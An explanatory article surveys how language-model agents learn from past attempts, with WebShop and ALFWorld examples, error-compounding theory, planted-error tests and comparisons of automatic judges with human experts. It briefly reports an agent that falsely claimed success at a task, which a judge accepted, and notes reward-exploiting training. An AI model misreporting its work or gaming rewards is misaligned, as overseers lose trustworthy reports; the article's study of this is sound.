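# How language-model agents learn from their own attempts: self-written guidelines, search, and the limits of self-improvement

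## What an agent records and how it can learn from it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads a web page or a tool's output, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats this until the task ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, divides such a system into the model and a "harness" of ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the loop running.

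Every attempt leaves a record, but many agents make no further use of it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) that these agents start each task afresh, so they repeat old mistakes and rediscover strategies that earlier attempts had already found. Researchers have tried two main ways of using the record. One turns it into short written guidelines, which the agent sees in the situations they fit. The other searches over possible actions and trains the model on the results. How reliably either works depends a good deal on how one judges whether an attempt went well.

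### One shopping task, step by step

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a mock online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a written request. The agent can either type a search query or click a button. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes one full purchase, for a customer who wants a sixteen-pack of apple-cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50.

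| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and a search box | None | Search for the product, using most of the words of the request |
| 2 | Fifty results, led by a $85 pack of strawberry-banana crisps, a variety pack of fruit snacks and a pack of banana crisps | The first has the wrong flavour and the second is the wrong product; the third is banana, so check it first | Open the third product |
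| 3 | A $12.99 item with a choice of flavours and packs of 6, 8 or 16 | It comes in apple cinnamon and in a pack of 6, and seems good to buy | Choose apple cinnamon |
| 4 | Confirmation of the flavour | None | Choose the pack of 16 |
| 5 | Confirmation of the size | None | Buy |

The agent scored 1.0, the maximum. A second agent, prompted to act without writing any reasoning, opened the $85 pack at the top of the list, bought it without choosing a flavour and scored 0.125.

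In its written reasoning for step 3, the agent mentions the pack of 6, which is wrong, but it then clicks the correct pack of 16. Anyone who drew lessons from the reasoning alone would misdescribe this purchase.

The shop computes its score from a checklist that the agent never sees in full:

score = product-type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

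Suppose the banana-chip request specified one attribute (freeze-dried) and two options (flavour and size). The $85 pack would then match one of four requirements, and multiplying that quarter by a type match of one half would give a score of 0.125.

### The same record in symbols

At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its state sₜ is a summary of everything recorded so far: the request, o₁, a₁ and so on up to oₜ. (Some researchers call this the "context". In classical control theory, "state" means the true condition of the environment, including things the agent cannot observe, such as the shop's hidden checklist.) A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. In ReAct's version of the loop, a piece of written reasoning also counts as an action, which changes the agent's state but not the environment.

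A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with a reward rₜ after each action:

τ = (o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a method for writing guidelines tied to particular states, defines the aim of learning as raising the expected return on tasks the agent meets later. In the shopping example, every reward before the purchase is zero and the last one is 1.0, so the return is 1.0. This is an outcome reward, a single score given at the end. It doesn't show which of the five actions earned it, and working that out is called the problem of credit assignment.

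### Three places where learning can happen

We can write the policy more fully as π(a | s, m; θ), where m is any extra text in the prompt and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. An agent can improve through a change to m, a change to θ, or a better way of choosing among the policy's candidate actions.

Changing m takes the fewest resources. The model stays frozen, and the harness adds raw experience (past trajectories as they happened) or condensed experience (lessons distilled from them) to the prompt. People can read, correct or delete this text, and the method works with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. Stored experience can raise success rates substantially, but it can also lower them. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhang and colleagues measured a WebShop success rate of 42.3% without stored experience and 79.7% with their own system, which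 supplies both lessons and whole successful trajectories. Two of the four rival methods they tested, ReasoningBank and MemP, reduced the same model's success rate to 39.7% and 36.3%.

Search leaves m and θ unchanged and uses more computation for each decision. In a simple version, the agent proposes several actions, compares them and executes one. *cotomi Act* (2026), which describes a browser agent, reports a gain of 3.9 percentage points from combining this kind of selection with splitting tasks into parts. Tree search follows several actions through further steps and returns to the most promising point. This requires an environment in which steps can be undone or replayed, and some steps, such as a real purchase, are hard to undo. The results of a search are lost when the task ends unless someone saves them as text in a prompt or as training data.

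The third place is θ, the model's weights. In an early example, Yao and colleagues took 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers and trained smaller models on them. On questions that require several Wikipedia lookups, the trained model with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method they tried on a model with 62 billion. But training requires computing power and access to the weights, and a person can't read and correct what the model has learned. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that work on language models long treated the weights as the main place of learning, and that learning while the model is in use has only recently become more prominent.

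### ReAct, Reflexion and ExpeL

The loop in the table above comes from ReAct, published in October 2022. Its prompt contains a few worked examples in which a person alternates reasoning with actions, and the model continues the pattern. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of tasks, while the best prompt without reasoning solved 45%. Yao and colleagues show one of the failures, in which an agent tries to clean a knife before walking to the sink, then repeats the same useless commands until the attempt ends.

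*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct's performance comes from interleaving reasoning with actions. In its ALFWorld experiments, performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. Whichever explanation is right, ReAct carries nothing over from one attempt to the next.

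*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to the agent. An evaluator scores each attempt. After a failure, the model reads its own trajectory and writes a short account of what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next try at the same task. The memory holds at most three of these accounts. Over 12 consecutive trials, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while ReAct with the same restarts but no reflection stopped improving after six or seven trials. A task counted as solved if any trial solved it, so this result is not comparable with success rates from a single attempt. On WebShop, the method failed. The researchers stopped the runs after four trials without improvement and judged the agent's reflections unhelpful.

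*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies lessons from training tasks to new ones. The agent first practises on the training tasks, retrying as in Reflexion, so many tasks yield both a failed and a successful trajectory. A model compares these pairs, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and maintains a list of general rules that it can add to, edit, or vote up and down. The agent then gets one attempt at each new task, and its prompt includes the whole list and several past successes on similar tasks. Compared with ReAct, ExpeL raised success on ALFWorld from 40% to 59% and accuracy on HotpotQA, the set of multi-lookup Wikipedia questions, from 28% to 39%.

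Tests of ExpeL's separate parts bear on the dispute about ReAct. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 50% of tasks with the rules alone and 55% with similar past successes alone. The full system fell to 42.5%, barely better than ReAct, when randomly chosen successes replaced the similar ones. This suggests that the critique is at least partly right, and that much of the benefit of experience in this environment comes from having a close example to imitate.

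### Lessons for a retry and lessons for later tasks

Reflexion and ExpeL both produce written lessons, but of different kinds. In one Reflexion example, an ALFWorld agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug but fails to use the lamp and gets no further. It then writes a reflection noting that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should start there next time. On the second attempt, it does so and succeeds. The same note would be useless or misleading in a house where the lamp is on a side table.

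One rule on ExpeL's list is to consider an item's nature and typical usage when searching for it. After practice, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, whereas ReAct had started with drawers and countertops. Unlike a retry note, which is valuable because it keeps the details of the room it came from, a rule like this has to leave them out.

General rules do not work well when the model writes them partly from the agent's reflections. When Zhao and colleagues added reflections to the model's source material, HotpotQA accuracy dropped from 39% to 29%, about the same as ReAct's. They suspect that some reflections contained invented claims, which misled the model as it wrote the rules. An agent can still benefit from using both rules and reflections when it attempts tasks. An ExpeL agent that solved 59.0% of ALFWorld tasks at the first attempt reached 64.2% after three rounds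 of Reflexion.

A lesson for retrying a task can only be tested on that task, but a lesson for later tasks needs to be tested on held-out tasks, which played no part in the learning, with a single attempt at each.

### Four sources of feedback

Reflexion and ExpeL both depend on a judgment of whether an attempt succeeded. That judgment can come from four sources, and Reflexion used all of them.

The most dependable feedback comes from checking against a known correct answer. In experiments on HotpotQA, the agent was told before each new trial whether its previous answer matched the correct one. An agent working for a real user seldom has this feedback, because users usually ask questions whose answers they don't know.

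The environment itself gives signals, such as a compiler error, a failed test, or ALFWorld's response "Nothing happens". These signals are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but often incomplete. ALFWorld indicates when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so Reflexion adds a rule of thumb: the agent stops to reflect if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. Using this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

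The researchers also tried using a language model to judge each ALFWorld trajectory as a success or a failure. A model judge can cover tasks for which nobody has written a check, but it makes errors of its own.

The last source is the agent itself. For programming problems, the Reflexion agent wrote its own unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected output, and used the results to decide whether to revise. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. Code that passed the agent's own tests was wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, and in those cases the agent stopped too early.

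A further experiment, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, measured the effects of test results and reflection separately. The model solved 60% unaided. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it kept editing code that already worked. With tests but no reflection it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. The sample is small, and the drop and the gain were only four problems each. Still, it is plausible that an agent's advice to itself does harm when nothing indicates whether there was a mistake to fix.

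### The test environments and current scores

Five environments recur in experiments on learning from attempts.

- ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent finds, cleans, heats, cools and places objects, sometimes over more than 50 steps. The usual test has 134 unseen games.
- WebShop holds 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. Human experts fully satisfied the request in 59.6% of cases.
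- WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a content-management system, a map service and the code-hosting site GitLab.
- AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps and the digital lives of about 100 people, according to Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Challenge*. The agent writes code that operates the apps through 457 commands. It has a normal and a harder test set.
- Live restaurant booking, the test for the search-and-training system Agent Q, takes place on a real reservation website, where pages and free tables can change between attempts.

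Scores from 2024 are out of date. That year, Fu and colleagues measured a score of 8.0% for a ReAct agent with GPT-4-turbo on WebArena's forum tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists OpenAI's Operator at 58.1% on WebArena in January 2025. By May 2026, *cotomi Act* had reached 75.7% on all 812 tasks and 80.4% on the 179 tasks with a human baseline, which was 78.2%. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict on those 179 tasks because WebArena's scorer sometimes marks failed attempts as successful and successful ones as failed. The highest entry on Steel.dev's tracker is WebTactix at 74.3%, but that score excludes 13 tasks, and its score on the full set is 73.2%.

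WebArena-Verified repairs the faulty scorer by adding audited reference answers and deterministic checks while keeping the original tasks, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The largest model in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 600 of the 812 tasks on WebArena-Verified, or 73.9%. On the newer and harder benchmark in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents, built on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both reached 62.3% within 50 steps.

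AppWorld scores have risen just as much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, which compiles results from the public leaderboard, lists two 2024 versions of GPT-4o at 27% and 47%. The best result on Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, from April 2026, is 89.3%, though only on the normal test set. Baseline scores have risen too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solves 74.9% of unseen ALFWorld games with no stored experience, while the GPT-3.5 agent in the 2024 AutoGuide experiments solved 54.5%. The newer agent may already do what a guideline had to teach the older one, so a method's gain in 2024 is a poor predictor of what it would add today.

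## Estimating how errors build up over a long task

An agent that fails half its tasks may be making a fatal mistake about once every fourteen steps. It may instead be making many more mistakes and repairing most of them, or working well until its first mistake and badly afterwards. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to measure which one an agent has before choosing how to improve it.

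### From steps to tasks

The simplest model treats a task as n steps. The agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task:

P(success) = pⁿ

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) reports that WebShop tasks take 6.8 steps on average and restaurant bookings on OpenTable take 13.9. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete about 71% of the shopping tasks (0.95^6.8) and 49% of the bookings (0.95^13.9). These estimates are slightly low when task lengths vary, because shorter tasks raise the success rate more than longer ones lower it.

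The formula also runs backwards. If an agent completes a share P of its tasks, its implied success per step is P^(1/n). For the booking agents in the Agent Q experiments, this gives:

| Booking agent | Bookings completed | Implied success per step | Implied errors per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, before training | 18.6% | 88.6% | 114 |
| After Agent Q's training | 81.7% | 98.6% | 14 |
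| With search as well | 95.4% | 99.7% | 3 |

The last improvement is only about one percentage point per step, but it removes three-quarters of the remaining errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same point as a length. The number of steps at which success falls to a share s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H at which an agent succeeds half the time (s = 50%) is about 14 steps if it gets each step right 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. A benchmark of short tasks would show barely any difference between the 99% and 99.9% agents.

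### What the formula leaves out

Agents can undo some errors. An agent that selects the wrong pack size while shopping can still click the right one before buying. If an agent errs at a rate e per step and repairs a share r of its errors in time, its success rate over n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With errors at 5% of steps, the booking agent completes 49% of tasks if it repairs nothing, 70% if it repairs half its errors and 87% if it repairs four-fifths. The 98.6% in the table could therefore mean an error rate of 1.4% with no repairs, or an error rate of 5% with about 70% of errors repaired, and we can't tell which from success rates alone.

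Some steps also matter more than others. A booking agent might make mistakes only when picking the date, which it gets wrong half the time. It would complete 50% of its tasks, so the formula would assign it a 95% success rate per step, even though one good guideline about the calendar might prevent nearly all of its failures.

Errors are also correlated. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong for the same reason. Errors are correlated across attempts as well. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, a second try adds nothing. If its errors were independent, a second try would raise success from 50% to 75%.

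### Imitating an expert over a long task

Imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert, has a more exact theory of how errors compound. Its simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded state. After its first mistake, the policy may reach a state that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

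Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps, ε the learner's error rate in the states that the expert visits, and J the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. For the learner π and the expert π*,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

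A rough derivation shows where the square comes from. The first mistake falls on any given step with a probability of about ε, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong. Adding up ε × (steps remaining) over a task of T steps gives about T²ε/2 bad steps on average. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is five bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, but in many tasks errors grow more slowly than in this worst case.

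Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins by training a policy on the expert's recordings. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the whole set and repeats the process. With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

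J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

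DAgger needs the states an agent actually reaches and the correct action in each one, and an agent's own attempts supply only the states. In recent work on language-model agents, a stronger model supplies the actions. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts a software task and an expert model finishes it. The paper also finds that the student's situations differ more from the expert's as an attempt goes on. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes actions from a student and a teacher model while collecting attempts, then trains the student on the teacher's labels.

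Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that learning from recordings alone has to carry a quadratic cost. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, which penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Their proof considers whole trajectories. A learner that makes all the expert's choices loses nothing, and one that departs from them anywhere loses at most R, the range of the total reward. Training on n recordings limits the probability of any departure. With J now standing for reward, the result for a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

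J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent. The length of the task does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, then R = 1, and longer tasks need no more recordings than short ones.

This holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and the set of possible policies does not grow with the length of the task, which is plausible when one set of weights handles every step. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn a full point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. When the expert acts partly at random, the loss can again grow quadratically. The loss can also depend on length if the learner cannot quite represent the expert. When the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, improves on cloning for every class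 of policies.

In the experiments, the gap between learner and expert stayed flat as a simulated walking task and an Atari game got longer. But the gap grew with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex network to represent the expert.

Real agents are likely to break some of these conditions. A small model trained on a larger model's trajectories may be unable to reproduce them, and the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, makes cloning worse on longer tasks. Experts also make mistakes, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when their recorded actions are noisy, the error from learning on recordings alone can grow exponentially with task length. Learning in the states the learner reaches avoids this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning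 when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can also compound exponentially in robotics, where actions are continuous, even if the expert's actions aren't noisy. It contrasts this with cloning on discrete tokens such as words, where errors grow at most polynomially. The theory therefore doesn't determine how badly errors will build up for a given web or coding agent.

### Errors in the agent's own history

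Language models have an additional difficulty, because their earlier outputs become part of the input for the next step. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, so one wrong total does not automatically make later turns wrong.

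All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but self-conditioning persisted. One plausible reason for self-conditioning is that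 language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers, removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly could do no more than six.

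Other fixes helped less. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without thinking, but this method suits a running total, where the model needs nothing older than the last total. Asking models to recheck their previous answers helped the Gemma3 models until the extra text filled their context windows, but the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

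Adding up numbers is very different from agent tasks such as booking a table, so Sinha and colleagues read through annotated failures from agent benchmarks. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The ReAct agent that kept trying to clean a knife while away from the sink would fit this pattern. These figures are rough, since an agent can also repeat itself because its plan was bad from the start.

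### Do newer models still do this?

Thinking does not seem to solve the problem in general. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models working on 8 kinds of reasoning task. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new attempts repeated the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor the models' own successful checks removed the effect. Training and cleaning up the context only partly reduced it.

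The running-total result probably differs because a thinking model can ignore its old answers and recompute the sum. A failed attempt at the same problem gives the model a ready-made line of reasoning to follow, and a method such as Reflexion has the model read it by design.

Newer models seem to vary in how well they resist the influence of earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on the same problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context. For GPT-4.1, accuracy in one condition was almost unrelated to accuracy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.13), so the problems it normally solved were little more likely than others to be solved after the wrong answers. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations don't show how far accuracy fell, because a model could do worse on every problem while the ranking of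 problems stayed the same.

Context length and earlier errors affect accuracy separately. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), changing whether earlier answers were correct changed the accuracy of later ones, and longer contexts lowered accuracy even when the share of correct earlier answers stayed fixed.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model carry out MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as a challenge to the pessimistic pⁿ estimate. It makes each operation reliable by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. This works well when each operation has one exact answer, which is less often true of a click on a web page.

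### Plotting success against task length

A first check is to plot the logarithm of the success rate against the number of steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the points would fall on a straight line with slope ln(p), where p is the probability of getting a single step right. A curve that steepens suggests that later steps fail more often, while one that flattens is harder to interpret.

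In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed as a baseline that an agent's chance of failing per unit of time stays constant throughout a task. He measured a task's length by the time a human needs for it, rather than by the number of steps. The agent then has a half-life, so if it has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because success on long tasks falls more slowly than a half-life predicts.

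An agent's success rate can fall more slowly as tasks get longer even if the agent does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 80%. Overall success is 64% at 5 steps, 51% at 10, 41% at 20 and 33% at 40. The overall error rate appears to fall from 4.6% per step between 5 and 10 steps to 1.1% between 20 and 40, although it is constant within every task. The apparent rate falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the later figures mostly reflect the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a flattening curve of the kind researchers have fitted to agents is compatible with error rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

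Running every task several times helps, because it shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. But comparing short and long tasks can still mislead, because the opening steps of a long task can be harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, using chains of simple arithmetic whose first 24 steps were identical. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. On gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew to 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which for Qwen3-8B added only 144 tokens.

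The lesson from arithmetic chains also applies to designing agent tests, although the chains aren't agent tasks. Testers should record at fixed checkpoints whether the agent is still on course, and include some tasks in short and long versions that start with the same steps. If the agent does worse on those steps in the long version, shortening or reorganising the input may help more than teaching it the steps.

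### Planting an error and measuring recovery

Even with a good curve, researchers cannot tell whether the agent rarely makes errors or makes them often and repairs them. The direct test is to introduce a mistake and see whether the agent repairs it.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on a ledger task in which the model numbers each record it processes. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Adding a reminder of the last correct number before each message brought all 20 runs back to the correct count within two steps. An agent can therefore have an error rate near zero and still be unable to recover from an error without a reminder.

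When Serval disrupted the count with irrelevant text at every step, a single reminder after the first error did not reliably correct the model. Of 15 runs, 5 never recovered and another 4 recovered but later went wrong again. This is a harsh test, because the instructions required the model to carry the count forward. The reminder also came from a program that knew the right answer, which a working agent would need to get from somewhere.

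For agents that use tools, the planted error should look like one they could make. The protocol in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts the first tool call and replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or a date shifted by 180 days. The agent receives the result of the altered call and continues. *SSCBench* (2026) plants a fault only in tasks that the agent has already solved without one, so failures are less likely to come from tasks the agent could never do. It also records when evidence against the false information reaches the agent, to distinguish agents that ignore a contradiction from those that never receive one.

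Solving a task once does not make it a sure success, so a clean comparison is still necessary. A workable procedure is:

1. Save the agent's state at a fixed step in tasks it has solved.
2. Continue several runs from that state unchanged, and several with one plausible error planted.
3. Record whether the agent detects the error, how many steps it takes to correct it, and whether it completes the task.
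4. Divide the success rate with the error by the success rate without it.

If the agent completes 80% of the unchanged runs and 60% of the altered ones, its chance of success after that error is 75% of what it would have been without it. The figure will differ between errors, and irreversible errors need to be tested in a copy of the environment where they do no harm.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes by itself, so *When to Intervene?* (2026) records errors that arise naturally in web tasks and whether the agent recognises and recovers from them. Final success can also hide poor error handling. *ParaRecover* (2026) starts agents in erroneous states. Every model's plans could complete at least 89% of tasks in later rounds, but mainstream models averaged below 70 on the benchmark's score for diagnosing and responding to the errors.

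Together, the two diagnostics indicate where to intervene. If failures are concentrated at one kind of step, the agent needs a guideline or training examples for that step. If accuracy falls as the history gets longer, even when the history is correct, the agent needs a shorter history or regular reminders of the facts it must carry forward. If the agent rarely makes mistakes but cannot recover from them, it needs practice in the states that follow a mistake, which recordings of flawless attempts do not contain.

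## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

An agent can learn the wrong thing from an accurately recorded attempt if the attempt is mislabeled. The mistakes in a failed purchase may become advice or training examples if it is scored as a success, and the agent may learn to avoid something that works if a success is scored as a failure.

### A high score for the wrong shoes

WebShop's score multiplies a product-type match by the share of requirements the purchase meets. One request in the benchmark is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The shop turns this into two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. Suppose an agent buys a suitable $80 pair but leaves the colour on red:

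score = 1 × (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75

The type match stops an agent from earning these points with an unrelated product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which can share attributes such as "cruelty-free" and even a pack size. But the type match doesn't check colour, so an agent can still earn points for shoes in the wrong colour. WebShop therefore also reports a success rate, which counts only purchases that score 1.0.

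The two measures can rank agents differently. An agent that always gets the colour wrong would average 0.75 and never succeed. An agent that gets everything right on 60% of requests and scores 0.25 on the rest would average 0.70, so training on the average score would favour the agent that never succeeds.

Something similar happened on a small scale when Yao and colleagues took an agent that had learned from human shoppers and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, while its success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%. That slip is too small to mean much, but the agent's score for options fell more clearly, from 45.2 to 38.9, even as its scores for attributes, product type and price rose. Its average attempt also shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8. A related but more serious problem occurs when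 models learn to exploit a flaw in the reward.

A stricter reward, 1 for a full match and 0 for anything else, would remove the incentive to settle for red shoes. But an agent that rarely succeeds would then get almost no signal to learn from.

### What each kind of check gets wrong

| Source of the verdict | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Someone has to write and maintain one for each task; running it costs almost nothing | Only tasks with a written check | Rejects valid work that its author did not foresee |
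| Execution signals, such as error messages | Almost nothing | Whether an action ran, seldom whether it served the goal | Shows no error when the agent does the wrong thing correctly |
| Judge model | At least one model call per attempt | Any task that someone can describe | Believes a convincing account of a failed attempt, or rejects a success for lack of evidence |
| The agent's own verdict | Little or nothing extra | Any task | Repeats the misunderstanding that caused the failure |

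Program checks err mostly by rejecting attempts that succeeded. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed test scripts' verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop-computer tasks. Every attempt the scripts accepted was a real success. But among the rejected attempts, one annotator found 37 valid ones and the other found 35, with 34 in common. In one of them, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script allowed only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg". In another, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

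A judge model avoids this rigidity. Agent Q, a booking system, uses a vision model to judge its attempts on a live website. Price is rarely the obstacle. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) puts the list-price cost of 1,000 comparisons between two written answers at $0.29 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $13.33 with Claude Opus 5.5 in thinking mode. Web attempts are often longer, so judging them would cost more.

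Using the same model as agent and judge is convenient, but the two may share blind spots. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, tested this on 32 attempts by GPT-5.4 Mini. A Gemini judge agreed with human annotators slightly more often than a judge from the agent's own model family did, but the sample is too small for this to be more than suggestive.

### Comparing judges with human experts

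The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people who have reviewed the same attempts. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentRewardBench* for 1,302 attempts by four models on five sets of web tasks. For each attempt, an expert recorded whether it succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. When a second expert labelled some of the attempts, the two agreed on whether the attempt had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

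Precision is the share of attempts a judge labels successful that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that it labels successful. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise of the 12 judge models, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

These figures explain why the rules understate success and the judge overstates it. A measured success rate equals the true rate × recall ÷ precision, which gives about two-thirds of the true rate for the rules and 1.19 times the true rate for the GPT-4o judge. The success rates on WebArena fit this pattern:

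| Agent | Human experts | GPT-4o judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The errors also vary between agents. According to the experts, GPT-4o was nine percentage points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL first.

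Many of the judge's mistakes came from taking the agent's claims as true. In one task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as a success. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described this as a purchase.

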